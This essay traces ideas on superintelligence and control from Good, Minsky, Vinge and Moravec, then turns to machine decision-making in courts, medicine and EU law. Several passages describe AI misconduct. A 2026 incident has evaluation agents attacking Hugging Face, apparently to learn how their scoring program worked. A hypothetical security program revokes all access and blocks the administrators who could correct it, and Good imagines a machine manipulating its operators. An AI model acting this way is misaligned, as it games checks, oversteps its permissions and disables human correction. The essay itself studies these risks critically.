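Good (1962) had already outlined a way to build such a machine. People would start with one that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, they could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, and for a little more, one with that of the baby Newton. They would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a much larger and more economical one.

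The fourth step follows from the definition. A machine that is better than people at design can design a better machine than people can. Since people designed that machine, it can design one better than itself. But an explosion requires repeated improvements that do not shrink too fast. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) calls this the "proportionality thesis", the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument, and Good takes it for granted in his short statement.

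Suppose each generation of machines is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last. After *n* generations, intelligence is 1.1ⁿ times its starting level, which passes 100 times in the 49th generation. Now suppose the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5 and so on, which is Chalmers's example of diminishing returns. Intelligence is then 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … times its starting level, which never rises above about 1.21 times. In this second case there is no intelligence explosion, even though every machine still designs a better one.

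Chalmers suspects that the gains might grow instead. He points out that a fairly small advantage in ability over an average person let Alan Turing design a computer, while the average person designs nothing important. This is weak evidence, because Turing also had decades of work in logic to build on, and many equally clever people designed nothing comparable.

In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published a related argument about speed. It supposes that computers double in speed every two years while people design them, and that machines with human ability then take over the design. The first doubling takes them two years. They now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three. All the doublings take 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 years, and the first ten, a thousandfold gain, take just under four. Physical limits would eventually stop the process. The machines would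 only need to design faster than people, not better, so diminishing gains in intelligence would not prevent this speedup. Slow factories might, because even a designer that thinks a thousand times faster has to wait for someone to make and test the chip.

Chalmers quotes Good's argument but stops just before the condition that the machine be docile. This condition is odd because a machine that truthfully tells people how to control it is already under control at that moment. People would want a method that kept working as the machine improved and also worked on its successors. They would have to take it largely on trust because they could not match the reasoning behind it.

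Good did not think a power switch would be enough. In the 1970 paper he imagined the machine recommending its own operators, well-paid older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. It could then replace them with robots, have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks", and later have them imprisoned or executed. Every stage before the last depends on someone accepting the machine's advice, so the story is as much about people surrendering their judgement as about superior intelligence. Good concluded that people must watch the "motivation" of machines, as they do with politicians.

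### A machine that works out ethics

In 1959 Good wrote that ultraintelligent machines might bring Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. In *Ethical machines*, a short paper that lukeprog dates to 1982, Good (1986) described a machine that could read the existing literature, infer one or more consistent ethical systems from it, and work out their consequences. He argued that an ultraintelligent machine should be able to do this, and that this was one reason not to fear it.

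Good also thought philosophers had made so little progress in 2,500 years that designers could not count on them to settle ethics first. He therefore did not rule out building the ultraintelligent machine and then asking it to solve the philosophical problems.

But a machine that can work out what people value will not necessarily act on it. Suppose two companies own machines that have read the same books and reached the same ethical conclusions. The first machine acts on those conclusions. The second does whatever earns the most money, and uses its knowledge of ethics to predict which actions will lead to complaints and lawsuits. If asked whether it is wrong to sell a heater that sometimes catches fire, both machines answer that it is, so an examiner who asked only moral questions could not tell them apart. The second machine still sells the heater if it calculates that nobody will trace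 the fires.

Good's idea would still help the designer of the first machine, who would not have to write out a complete list of human values because the machine could infer most of them. Chalmers adds that a machine's values may carry over to the machines it designs, so the effects of a good or bad start could last. Good also acknowledges that the literature might yield several consistent systems, and someone would still have to choose between them. The harder task is therefore giving machines an aim, which Good raised in 1959, while his later paper mostly concerns what a machine could know.

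### Minsky's servants

Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory, thought that people might not even manage to state the aim. In his *"Society of Mind" version of epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel, "True Names"* (Minsky, 1984), he predicted that programmers would soon stop spelling out procedures. They would express their intentions in words, gestures or examples, and "intention-understanding programs" would write the code. He warned that it is always dangerous to let a servant choose the means, whether or not the servant is a program. The more methods the servant can choose from, the more likely an accident becomes, and people may find out too late that it misinterpreted their goal.

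Suppose a company instructs the program that guards its computers to minimise the number of unauthorised changes to its records. The company has 100 such changes a year, and the program compares three methods.

| Method | Unauthorised changes per year | Effect on the company |
|---|---|---|
| Require stronger passwords | 30 | Slight nuisance |
| Make a manager approve every change | 5 | Slower work |
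| Cancel everyone's right to change anything | 0 | Work stops |

If the program controls only the passwords, it chooses the first method and the company is satisfied. If it also controls the accounts, it chooses the third, which carries out the instruction perfectly. A more capable program would only find this solution sooner. The company will also have trouble reversing it, because nobody now has the right to change anything. When an administrator tries to restore the accounts, the program blocks him as an intruder.

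The company could add a rule that its staff must be able to do their work. The program might then restore the clerks' accounts but not those of the administrators, who never enter records but are the only people able to correct the program.

The villain of Vinge's novella *True Names*, the Mailman, is a program of this kind. A team at the US National Security Agency, which handles code-breaking and secure communications, tries to automate the protection of computer systems. The team writes a small program that can live inside a large system and gradually grow in power, independently of its operators' policies or mistakes. Managers cancel the project, but someone apparently leaves a copy running. Years later the program is taking over the network and protecting it from everyone, including its owners. The flaw is in the specification, since making the program immune to its operators' mistakes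 also prevents them from correcting it.

Minsky's afterword lists the Mailman as a machine with its own ambitious motives, but the character who works out what the Mailman was explains that it "was only doing what he had been designed to do". The novella therefore supports Minsky's warning about misinterpreted goals better than his summary of the story does.

Minsky also doubted that people know what they want, so more careful wording would not fully solve the problem. He thought people deceive themselves when they believe they have a clear wish and just cannot express it, because nobody has a single, pure set of wishes at the centre of the mind. The company in the example may not realise how much it relies on its administrators until it sees a solution that does without them.

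Minsky considered programs that make themselves more powerful the "ultimate risk". He expected people to build them partly to save themselves the effort of working out their own desires. He suggested that anyone offered three wishes by a genie would first wish to know what they wanted most. Good's proposal to build the machine and then ask it about ethics is very close to this wish. If the machine already has the wrong aim when people ask, they have no reason to expect an honest answer.

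Minsky added that with such powerful machines, "the slightest accident of careless design" could put their goals ahead of people's. His examples all came from fiction, including the robots of Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands*, which protect people from themselves. These stories do not show that a slight accident would be enough. People routinely correct faulty programs, so his claim is most plausible for a program that gains power faster than people can find the fault.

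### Vinge, Fredkin, Drexler and Moravec

Vinge, who taught at San Diego State University, emphasised how little anyone could predict. In a column in the January 1983 issue of the magazine Omni, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that human history would then reach "a kind of singularity", as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. As a novelist, he had noticed that writers who set a story more than a century in the future had to put a nuclear war in between, to slow progress enough to keep the story's world intelligible. In his own list, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge calls the column his "first in-print fling at the Singularity".

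Vinge's claim goes too far if it means that nobody could foresee anything about such a world. Berliner and Day could not predict the moves of Thompson's chess program, but they knew it would delay defeat as long as possible. People who know a machine's aim can often predict the outcome without knowing the method. If they are wrong about the aim, they lose this ability too, so the problem Minsky described makes the one Vinge described worse.

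In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, reprinted by The Decoder, Vinge writes that Good did not pursue the most disturbing consequences of his own argument. He argues that an ultraintelligent machine would not be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist at MIT, told Pamela McCorduck for *Machines Who Think* (1979), her history of AI, that he was fairly sure machines with goals of their own would come eventually, though there might be some way to postpone them. He thought it would be very hard to keep a machine as a slave if it was a million times more intelligent than its owner. Norbert Wiener had made a similar remark about slaves in 1960.

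Both comparisons assume that a highly intelligent machine would have goals of its own, as an animal or a slave does. Thompson's chess table played its ending perfectly without having any goals. Chalmers considers a machine that answers questions but has no goals, and thinks it might be less risky under a responsible controller. He doubts this would last, because someone would eventually build machines with more independence.

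*Engines of Creation* (1986), by the engineer K. Eric Drexler, is mainly about nanotechnology, the construction of machines molecule by molecule. Drexler expected AI systems to design these machines, and the machines to provide faster hardware for AI. He estimated that such hardware could think about a million times faster than a human brain. He considered thinking machines a basic threat to life on Earth, along with molecular machines that copy themselves. He still opposed one side halting its research, because the lead would pass to whoever continued. Chalmers heard similar reasoning from cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, who agreed that the government would not try to prevent thinking machines because a foreign power might then build them first.

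Hans Moravec, who built robots at Carnegie Mellon University, welcomed the prospect that Good and Fredkin feared. In *Mind Children* (1988) he described intelligent machines as humanity's descendants, who would one day go their own way while their aged parents faded out. He acknowledged the danger. In a passage that lukeprog quotes, he wrote that machines only as clever as people would have enormous advantages when competing with humans and would threaten human existence. Still, he thought people had little choice but to build them if human culture was to remain viable, because a deadly virus, an asteroid or some other disaster would sooner or later destroy a culture that stayed small.

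Moravec added that larger disasters happen less often, so a culture that grows fast enough has a chance of surviving forever. If a culture that never grows has a 10 per cent chance of being destroyed each century, its chance of lasting fifty centuries is about 0.5 per cent (0.9⁵⁰). If growth halves the danger every century, the chance of surviving forever is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × …, or about 81 per cent.

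The mathematics is sound, but the argument depends on what counts as "our culture". If machines replace people in the second century, a culture may survive for ever without any people in it. Someone who values human knowledge and art may accept this, but it doesn't help those who want people to survive. Good raised a further difficulty in 1970, when he wrote that a society of machines might carry on in complex and interesting ways even if no one was there to be interested.

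### The nearer danger

Michie and Johnston were as hopeful about creative machines as Good was. They predicted that computers would one day find original solutions to poverty, disease and political strife, and wrote that people might have no future without this technology. But they worried first about the "ultra-clever" machine, which did its task well but fell outside the human window.

Michie and Johnston's argument had fewer steps than Good's. It requires only that a company or government install an opaque system in a power station or a financial network and come to depend on it. Several such systems already existed. An ultra-clever machine need not improve itself or have motives of its own, so the argument does not depend on whether the proportionality thesis is true. Their demand for clarity would also restrict what people let Good's machine decide.

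They had good reason to think that Good's machine was still far away. They wrote that guiding a spacecraft to the Moon had become straightforward for a computer, but no robot could walk to the corner and buy a packet of cigarettes. They also printed estimates that, between 1955 and 1985, the computer industry's hardware performance for a given price had increased a millionfold, while programmers had become only 3.6 times more productive. If software was the obstacle, faster hardware alone would not produce a machine that could design its successor.

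The two authors wanted to solve the shortage of programmers with systems that could write software from a general statement of what the user needed. Minsky also hoped for such systems. They would have part of the ability described in Good's third premise, so solving the shortage this way would also be a step towards the machine that seemed so remote.

Many others in the field thought human-level AI was too distant to need any preparation. The Serbelloni group had said in 1972 that it was too early to act, and they had little reason to hurry over the next decade. Chalmers describes the history of AI as a series of optimistic predictions followed by disappointment. Some philosophers denied that human-level AI was possible. Hubert Dreyfus argued that no computer could reproduce human thought, and John Searle argued that a machine that behaved like a brain might still have no mind. Searle's objection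 has little to do with control because, as Chalmers points out, a machine that produced superintelligent results would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

Good had answered the objection that it was too early to consider such machines in 1970. He wrote that even if the chance of an ultraintelligent machine was small, the consequences would be so enormous that people should already be considering it. This is a good reason for a few people to think about the problem, which costs little, but a weaker reason to spend heavily on safeguards, because nobody knew what the machine would be like. An engineer designing controls in 1985 would probably have designed them for programs made of written rules. The sceptics were right about Good's timetable, since the twentieth century ended without an ultraintelligent machine.

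### AI research by AI in 2026

Companies now measure how much of their AI work is done by AI, which people could only speculate about in Good's day. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" at 26 per cent in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

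OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities.

A share of 26 per cent has a limited effect on the pace of research. If it measured working time and Claude did its part instantly, people would still have to do the other 74 per cent. Research could then go at most 1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast, if the tasks had to follow one another. At 90 per cent, the limit would be ten times. The rise from under 1 per cent in six months therefore matters more than the current level, if the company's own ratings are reliable.

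A self-sustaining explosion should make each year's progress larger than the last, but measurements so far do not show this. The research institute Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single index of what AI systems can do. In September 2026 it reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Progress was fast but had barely accelerated, with the score rising from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra thirteen months later, or about 16 points a year.

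The index is not conclusive because, as Chalmers points out, almost any measure that shows an explosion can be rescaled so that it no longer shows one. If each point on the index stands for the same percentage gain in ability, a steady rise of 14 points a year is already exponential growth. But if gains in ability accelerated further gains strongly enough, even this line would bend upwards.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, asks in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026) why the acceleration has not appeared, and reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues set AI agents to work on research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that AI can take over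 most of the coding long before it can replace researchers' judgement. If so, progress will depend on how quickly people can choose research questions and check the results.

In October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that the singularity had begun that year. Under Vinge's 1983 definition, that would mean the world was passing beyond human understanding. The companies' figures show machines doing more of the work on their successors, which is closer to Good's premise about machine design than to Vinge's conclusion.

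### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The attack on the company Hugging Face in July 2026 is closer to Minsky's warning than to Good's. It happened while OpenAI was testing its agents' skill in computer security. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

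METR concluded that the agents' main purpose seemed to be to find out how the evaluation's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. This conclusion is uncertain because it rests partly on the agents' written reasoning, which can be incomplete. If METR is right, the agents pursued something related to success in the test by a method that the testers had not intended and would have forbidden. Like the servant in Minsky's afterword, they had too large a choice of means, since they could reach computers outside the test.

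The incident also counts against Good's reassurance. The agents ran on models trained on a huge amount of human writing, which must have included the idea that breaking into another company's computers is wrong. The agents are therefore unlikely to have acted out of ignorance of what people value.

The attack did not require agents more intelligent than people. Michie and Johnston were right to expect trouble from much more limited machines, but they expected it from systems that were too opaque, and in this case the agents' written reasoning helped investigators. People could still stop the agents, but took nine days from the start of the attack to identify them. According to OpenAI's technical report and press coverage, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI then moved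 to contain them.

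## Decisions that should stay with people

Good and Minsky wrote about machines that might take decisions away from people. Hospitals and governments were already considering handing some decisions over on purpose, because programs seemed to make those decisions well. Joseph Weizenbaum held that people should never give up certain decisions, however good the results. The philosopher James Moor thought a program that passed its tests could in principle decide almost anything except what people's basic aims should be. Legislators mostly avoided choosing between these views. They required a person to take part in the decision but left it unclear how much that person had to do.

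### Weizenbaum's forbidden uses

In the last chapter of *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum described two kinds of computer project that he wanted his colleagues to refuse. The first kind, which he called obscene, included attacks on life itself, such as a proposal to connect an animal's brain and visual system to a computer. It also included any system that would replace a person in work that depends on "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love". The second kind was applications with irreversible side effects that nobody could entirely foresee. He would accept one of these only if it met a pressing human need that people could not easily meet another way.

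Weizenbaum's example of the second kind was automatic speech recognition. A University of St Andrews lecture slide, *And finally …*, lists his reasons. The system might cost too much even for a large hospital, the Navy might use it to control ships by voice, and someone might build machines to listen in on telephone calls. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) supported the last fear with press reports that the US National Security Agency was intercepting almost every cable and telex message leaving the country. He thought the agency wasn't doing the same with telephone calls only because computers could not yet understand them.

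He was right about the eavesdropping. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, which The Intercept reported on in 2015, describe how the agency learned to turn recorded speech into searchable text. But people who cannot type now dictate their letters, and deaf people read live captions, so the technology also met needs he had not recognised. Anyone who applies his second test has to predict both the harm and the need.

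Weizenbaum applied the first test, which does not depend on predictions, to judges. He reported that John McCarthy had asked what judges know that people cannot tell a computer, and had answered "nothing". Weizenbaum called the question itself "a monstrous obscenity". He conceded that a computer could make judicial decisions and might even get some of them right, "but always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He argued that computers learn about the world differently from people, so their intelligence must remain alien to some human concerns. He set no upper limit on that intelligence, so building a more intelligent machine would not have met his objection.

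One of Weizenbaum's critics was Bruce Buchanan, a Stanford computer scientist who was helping to develop MYCIN, the program that advised doctors on infections. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, objected that almost any interesting research on energy, communication or transport would have unforeseeable side effects. Weizenbaum's exception for pressing needs weakens this objection, because it would allow much of that research. Buchanan objected more convincingly to Weizenbaum's wish that people be treated as "whole persons", since people sometimes prefer to be anonymous, as they are when they vote.

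Buchanan also complained that Weizenbaum relied on conscience and that he questioned whether anyone needed to give reasons for stopping dangerous research. Nobody can check another person's conscience. Downes, a Canadian writer on education, considers the two tests the weaker part of Weizenbaum's case and quotes his admission that his judgements had no moral force except on himself. Legislators could not enforce a rule that binds only the scientist who accepts it.

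By 1980 Weizenbaum had also offered a minimal rule: "Don't use computers to do what people ought not do" (quoted in Fuchs-Kittowski, 2023). Hardly anyone would disagree, but the rule doesn't help decide whether to use computers in sentencing or medicine, because that work ought to be done.

### McCarthy's reply

McCarthy had drafted a hostile review of the book, and in April 1976 the two men exchanged replies within two days. Among other things, they disagreed about computer psychotherapy, and that dispute applies to any service a machine might take over. Weizenbaum pointed out that a treatment can succeed by the usual measure and still do terrible harm. Surgeons had "cured" certain mental disorders by lobotomy, an operation that cuts connections in the front of the brain. He feared that a patient treated by a machine would come to see himself as a mere object, which he refused to call a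 cure.

McCarthy (1976), in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, preferred to say that lobotomy cures nobody, because it destroys essential parts of the personality. This wording matters in practice because researchers can look for personality damage in a trial if it counts as a side effect. McCarthy therefore asked what could be immoral about trying to write such a program, "assuming the precautions customary in medicine for testing efficacy and side-effects". He thought the work premature and knew of no program he would support.

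His answer deals with harm to the patient, but Weizenbaum also feared that machine therapy would change what a whole culture believes about being human. An ordinary trial could not detect such a change, because the treated patients and the comparison group live in the same culture. Weizenbaum stated this fear as a belief and gave no evidence for it.

McCarthy also denied that different experience makes understanding impossible. He wrote that people who are both deaf and blind develop views of the world surprisingly similar to everyone else's. The example refutes the claim that any large difference in experience prevents understanding, but it is less relevant to computers, because deaf-blind people have human bodies, families and needs.

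McCarthy also worried about power. If scientists call a line of research obscene, others will start asking how to prevent it, and he wanted a definition that would let a "poor AI graduate student" know he was not guilty. The argument continued after the book's reviews. Donald Michie debated Weizenbaum on British television in 1984, and McCarthy (1986) was still answering Weizenbaum in *Reply to Weizenbaum*. Tebbutt (1984), in *Good Data Going Bad*, a column on the debate, found Michie smug and Weizenbaum barely able to put his case, but agreed with Weizenbaum that computers would recommend actions without any sense of human values.

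### Moor's test of competence

Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, began with the objection that computers never really decide anything. He distinguished a narrow sense of deciding, merely picking an option, from a broad sense that includes finding and weighing the options. A tossed coin decides only in the narrow sense, but the checkers program Wiener had discussed decided in the broad sense because it looked ahead and evaluated the positions it might reach.

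Moor argued that computers can make decisions even when people use them to do so, just as a president makes decisions even though Americans use him for that purpose. The comparison distinguishes the ability to decide from the power to decide, which comes from holding a position with authority. Many people may be able to make presidential decisions, but only the president has the power to make them. When people give a computer this power, they also give it control.

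Moor thought that evidence should settle how well a computer makes decisions, and that nobody yet knew whether computers would match people at most intellectual tasks. He proposed two kinds of evidence, the computer's record and the justifications it gives. The record is enough when a decision has clear standards, such as which horse to back. If a gambler keeps picking winners, it hardly matters that he cannot say why. When the standards are fuzzy, it may be impossible to count how many of a professor's grades were correct, for example, so anyone judging him has to look at his reasons.

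Moor thought that Weizenbaum had confused a lack of information with incompetence. A well-informed outsider can be a good judge of other people's affairs, and a computer may be able to choose the right treatment for an infection even though it can't get one itself. But an infection responds to the same drug whoever prescribes it, and Weizenbaum could reply that punishment is different because it partly expresses what one group of people thinks of another person's conduct.

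Even a competent computer might be the wrong one to decide, so Moor considered three possible limits and rejected them all:

- *Computers should never make decisions that people want to make.* People enjoy running their own lives, but if a program diagnosed disease far better than doctors did, the lives it saved would matter more.
- *Computers should never make decisions that people can make more competently.* Some work is so boring or dangerous that it would be better to accept a somewhat less competent machine.
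- *Computers should never make decisions that people cannot override.* Moor imagined computers that drive cars with far fewer deaths, and an accident rate that soars whenever people take over. In that case he saw a persuasive moral argument for preventing people from taking over.

He accepted one limit, that computers should never decide people's basic goals and values, or the priorities among them. His examples were promoting human life and happiness, reducing suffering and searching for truth. He also held that people have a continuing duty to ask what a computer is competent to do, how its competence has been shown, and why using it is better than leaving the decision to a person.

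Moor did not accept "the computer says so" as a justification. A company might announce that a computer had decided to lay off a fifth of the staff, when the computer had only identified the fifth who had worked there for the shortest time. Deborah Johnson and John Snapper reprinted Moor's article in a 1985 anthology, which Joho the Blog's *Computer Ethics 1985* describes. They placed the article at the end of a part on responsibility, after papers mainly about legal liability.

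### A program that passes sentence

Suppose a court is offered a program that reads a convicted burglar's file and recommends a sentence. Under Moor's test, the court first asks for the program's record. The court can measure part of that record, such as how many released prisoners commit another crime within two years. But nobody can observe what an imprisoned man would have done if free, and no later event shows whether his sentence was just. The court must therefore examine the program's reasons, compare them with those of judges, and ask what it would gain by using the program.

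The limit on values causes trouble here. Suppose the program recommends prison whenever the chance of another violent crime is above a certain cutoff. If the cutoff is 50 per cent, then among defendants just above it, the court imprisons about one person who would not have committed another violent crime for every one who would have. If the cutoff is 20 per cent, it imprisons about four for every one. Whoever sets the cutoff decides how much liberty to give up for how much safety, and so sets a priority among basic values. The people in charge could set it openly, but if the program learns from past sentences, it may end up with a cutoff that nobody consciously chose.

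Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, argues that people cannot keep values out of a computer's decisions because the two are intertwined. This is a serious objection to Moor's limit. The limit can still hold if it requires people to find and approve the values in a program, but that is far more work than forbidding the program to rewrite a list of human goals.

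Weizenbaum would have rejected the program whatever its record, since he thought that judging someone required an understanding no computer could have. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, published at Oxford, makes this view more precise. It accepts that a computer's decisions need not be morally worse than a person's, but argues that they differ in kind. Someone harmed by a moral agent can say that the agent has wronged him, and a computer that cannot grasp what pain or death means is not a moral agent.

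This is a reason for a person to pass sentence even if a program would choose the same sentence. It also applies when no computer is involved. From 1987 until 2005, American federal judges had to use a table that set a range of months in prison based on the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's criminal record, and they had limited room to depart from it. Although a human judge passed sentence, a commission had made much of the judgement years earlier, when it wrote the table.

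In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld a six-year prison sentence for Eric Loomis, whose judge had seen a risk score from a program called COMPAS. Its maker kept the weights in the formula secret. The court allowed judges to consider such scores with written warnings about their limits, but not to let them determine the sentence. Moor would have wanted better evidence, since the secrecy meant Loomis was not given a full justification for his score, and justification matters most when the standards are fuzzy.

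### Two medical programs on trial

The best support for Moor's approach came from medicine. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, tested MYCIN on ten patients with meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. For each patient they collected MYCIN's recommendation, the treatment the patient had received, and the choices of five Stanford specialists, a trainee specialist, a junior doctor and a medical student. Eight outside experts then rated all ten treatments for each patient without knowing that one came from a computer, so each source of treatment received 80 ratings.

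| Source of the treatment | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 |
|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) |
| Lowest-rated Stanford specialist | 34 (42.5%) |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) |

MYCIN's treatments covered every treatable organism in the trial. Its lead over the best specialist was only two ratings, which means little with ten patients, but the trial shows that MYCIN performed about as well as specialists on these cases. It also shows how fuzzy the standards were, since the outside experts rejected more than a third of the best-rated set of treatments. Ten cases of one disease could not establish how well the program would perform on other infections.

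A surgeon in Leeds, Tim de Dombal, had already tested a program on a question with clearer answers: the cause of sudden abdominal pain. The program calculated the most likely cause from the records of earlier patients. For example, if 30 of every 100 such patients have appendicitis, and a certain tenderness occurs in 80 per cent of these and 20 per cent of the others, then 24 patients have both appendicitis and the tenderness, and 14 have the tenderness without appendicitis. The chance that a patient with the tenderness has appendicitis is therefore 24 ÷ 38, or about 63 per cent. The program repeated this calculation for many symptoms and several diseases.

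*Computer-aided Diagnosis of Acute Abdominal Pain* (de Dombal et al., 1972) compared a diagnostic program with doctors on 304 patients as they arrived at the hospital. The program was right in 91.8 per cent of cases, and the most senior doctor to see each patient was right in 79.6 per cent. Doctors still had to examine the patients and record the symptoms the program used.

The doctors also improved during the trial. A second report, in 1974, found that the share of appendicitis patients whose appendix burst before surgery fell from 36 to 4 per cent, then rose again after the trial ended. Filling in a careful form and learning the correct diagnosis soon afterwards may have helped the doctors as much as the computer's advice.

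Adams and colleagues (1986) then studied 16,737 patients at eight centres. Doctors' first diagnoses were correct in 45.6 per cent of cases before the hospitals introduced the system, and in 65.3 per cent afterwards. The study compared two periods, so other changes could have contributed to the improvement. But it tested the arrangement most hospitals would want, in which a doctor uses the program and still makes the decision.

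### Who answers for a wrong answer

Experts judged MYCIN's treatment unacceptable in 28 of 80 ratings. If a doctor followed such advice and the patient died, the trial results would not show who was to blame. The doctor prescribed the drug, but a specialist may have supplied a bad rule, a programmer may have entered it wrongly, or a laboratory may have reported the wrong bacterium. The hospital chose to use the program and may not have provided the training.

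A program's good record can make the doctor's position harder. The family may accuse him of trusting a machine if he follows its bad advice, or ask why he ignored a program with a better record than his own if he wrongly overrules it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains that questions about responsibility serve several purposes, including deciding who must pay compensation and preventing the next failure. These tasks may fall to different people. For example, an insurer can pay for the harm, but only the programmer can correct the rule.

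In 1985 the journal Metaphilosophy published two papers on responsibility for what computers do. John Snapper's *Responsibility for Computer-Based Errors* considered who should answer for computer errors. William Bechtel's *Attributing Responsibility to Computer Systems* examined whether the system itself could bear some of the responsibility. Bechtel connected this question with intentionality, the property of being about something, as a belief is about the world. A symbol in an ordinary program may be about an infection, for example, but only because people use it that way. Bechtel thought that a system which learned from its surroundings and adapted to them might have states that were about the world regardless of how people used them.

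His argument would not have covered MYCIN, which did not learn from its patients. Holding a system responsible would achieve little even if it met his condition, because it has no money to compensate a widow and no licence to lose. Moor took the simpler view that computers cause the results of their decisions but are not legally or morally responsible for them. "One cannot sue a computer," he wrote. If people blame the program, those who could have prevented the error may escape blame.

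Weizenbaum's example was the secret American bombing of Cambodia. According to Tebbutt, computers replaced the coordinates of illegal targets in Cambodia with legitimate ones in Vietnam, and the Pentagon's computer then produced summaries that "proved" no such raids had taken place. Readers trusted the reports because they came from a computer. But someone had to write the program to make that substitution, so the reports hid a human decision, and a better program would not have fixed that.

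Buchanan had found a practical standard in Weizenbaum's own book. A competent manager understands the basis of a program's decisions and remains able and willing to override them. Buchanan wanted programs to give managers enough information to accept responsibility for the output. Designers therefore have an obligation too, since nobody can fairly hold a doctor responsible for advice he had no way to check.

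### French courts and American medical software

By then, France had put a similar idea into law. In 1974 Le Monde revealed a government plan called SAFARI to link official files on every citizen through a single identity number. Parliament responded with the data protection law of 6 January 1978. Its second article covered decisions that assessed someone's behaviour. Courts could not base these decisions on automated processing that defined the person's profile or personality. Government offices and private companies could use such processing, but not as the sole basis.

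The third article gave people the right to know and challenge the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them. For courts, the law came close to Weizenbaum's absolute refusal, and French law still contains an updated form of this ban. A French judge could not have based a sentence even partly on Loomis's score. The law allowed banks and welfare offices to use automated results, but required their decisions to rest on something else as well. It did not specify how much weight that other basis had to carry.

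In September 1987, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, published a draft policy under which software such as an expert system could escape active regulation if its makers intended "competent human intervention" before it had any effect on a patient's health. A doctor reading MYCIN's advice and then writing a prescription would count as such an intervention, but a program that set the dose on a drug pump by itself would not qualify for the exemption.

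The draft policy was convenient for software makers because it relied on the doctor as the safeguard instead of an official inspection. It assumed that a doctor competent to treat patients was also competent to catch the program's errors. The FDA never finalized the draft and withdrew it in 2005.

Congress set a stricter condition in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Advisory software is exempt from regulation as a medical device only if, among other things, health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely mainly on the software. This resembles Michie and Johnston's demand for decisions that people can examine and refute. In 2022 guidance, the FDA added that software for time-critical decisions did not qualify for the exemption, partly because professionals may not have time for such a review.

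### From the 1995 directive to the SCHUFA case

The French rule spread through European law. When the European Commission explained its proposed data protection directive in 1992, it warned that results from sophisticated software, "even expert systems", can look so objective that a human decision-maker gives them too much weight and abandons his responsibility. Article 15 of the 1995 directive gave people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. The right applied to decisions that evaluated matters such as a person's creditworthiness, conduct or performance at work, and that had legal effects or significantly affected that person.

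Since May 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has replaced that provision. It allows solely automated decisions of this importance only when they are necessary for a contract, when a law authorises them, or when the person gives explicit consent. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A separate directive covers criminal courts and permits such decisions only if a law authorises them and provides for human intervention.

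The word "solely" created an obvious loophole, which a German case tested. SCHUFA, the country's largest credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA disclosed the score and its general method but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said it only supplied information and the bank made the decision.

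If that had been right, neither the bank nor SCHUFA would have had to explain the score to the applicant. The bank could say that its employee had made the decision, and it couldn't have explained the score anyway. SCHUFA could, but it claimed to have decided nothing. On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on the score when granting or refusing the contract. The German court had found that banks refused almost all consumer loan applications from people with poor scores.

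The court based its ruling on what happens in practice rather than on who sends the letter. It did not define "strongly", so a bank that refuses 95 per cent of applicants with poor scores is probably covered, while one that refuses 60 per cent may not be. The court returned to the applicant's other problem in February 2025, in a case about the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complicated formula is not enough.

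### Article 14 and its new dates

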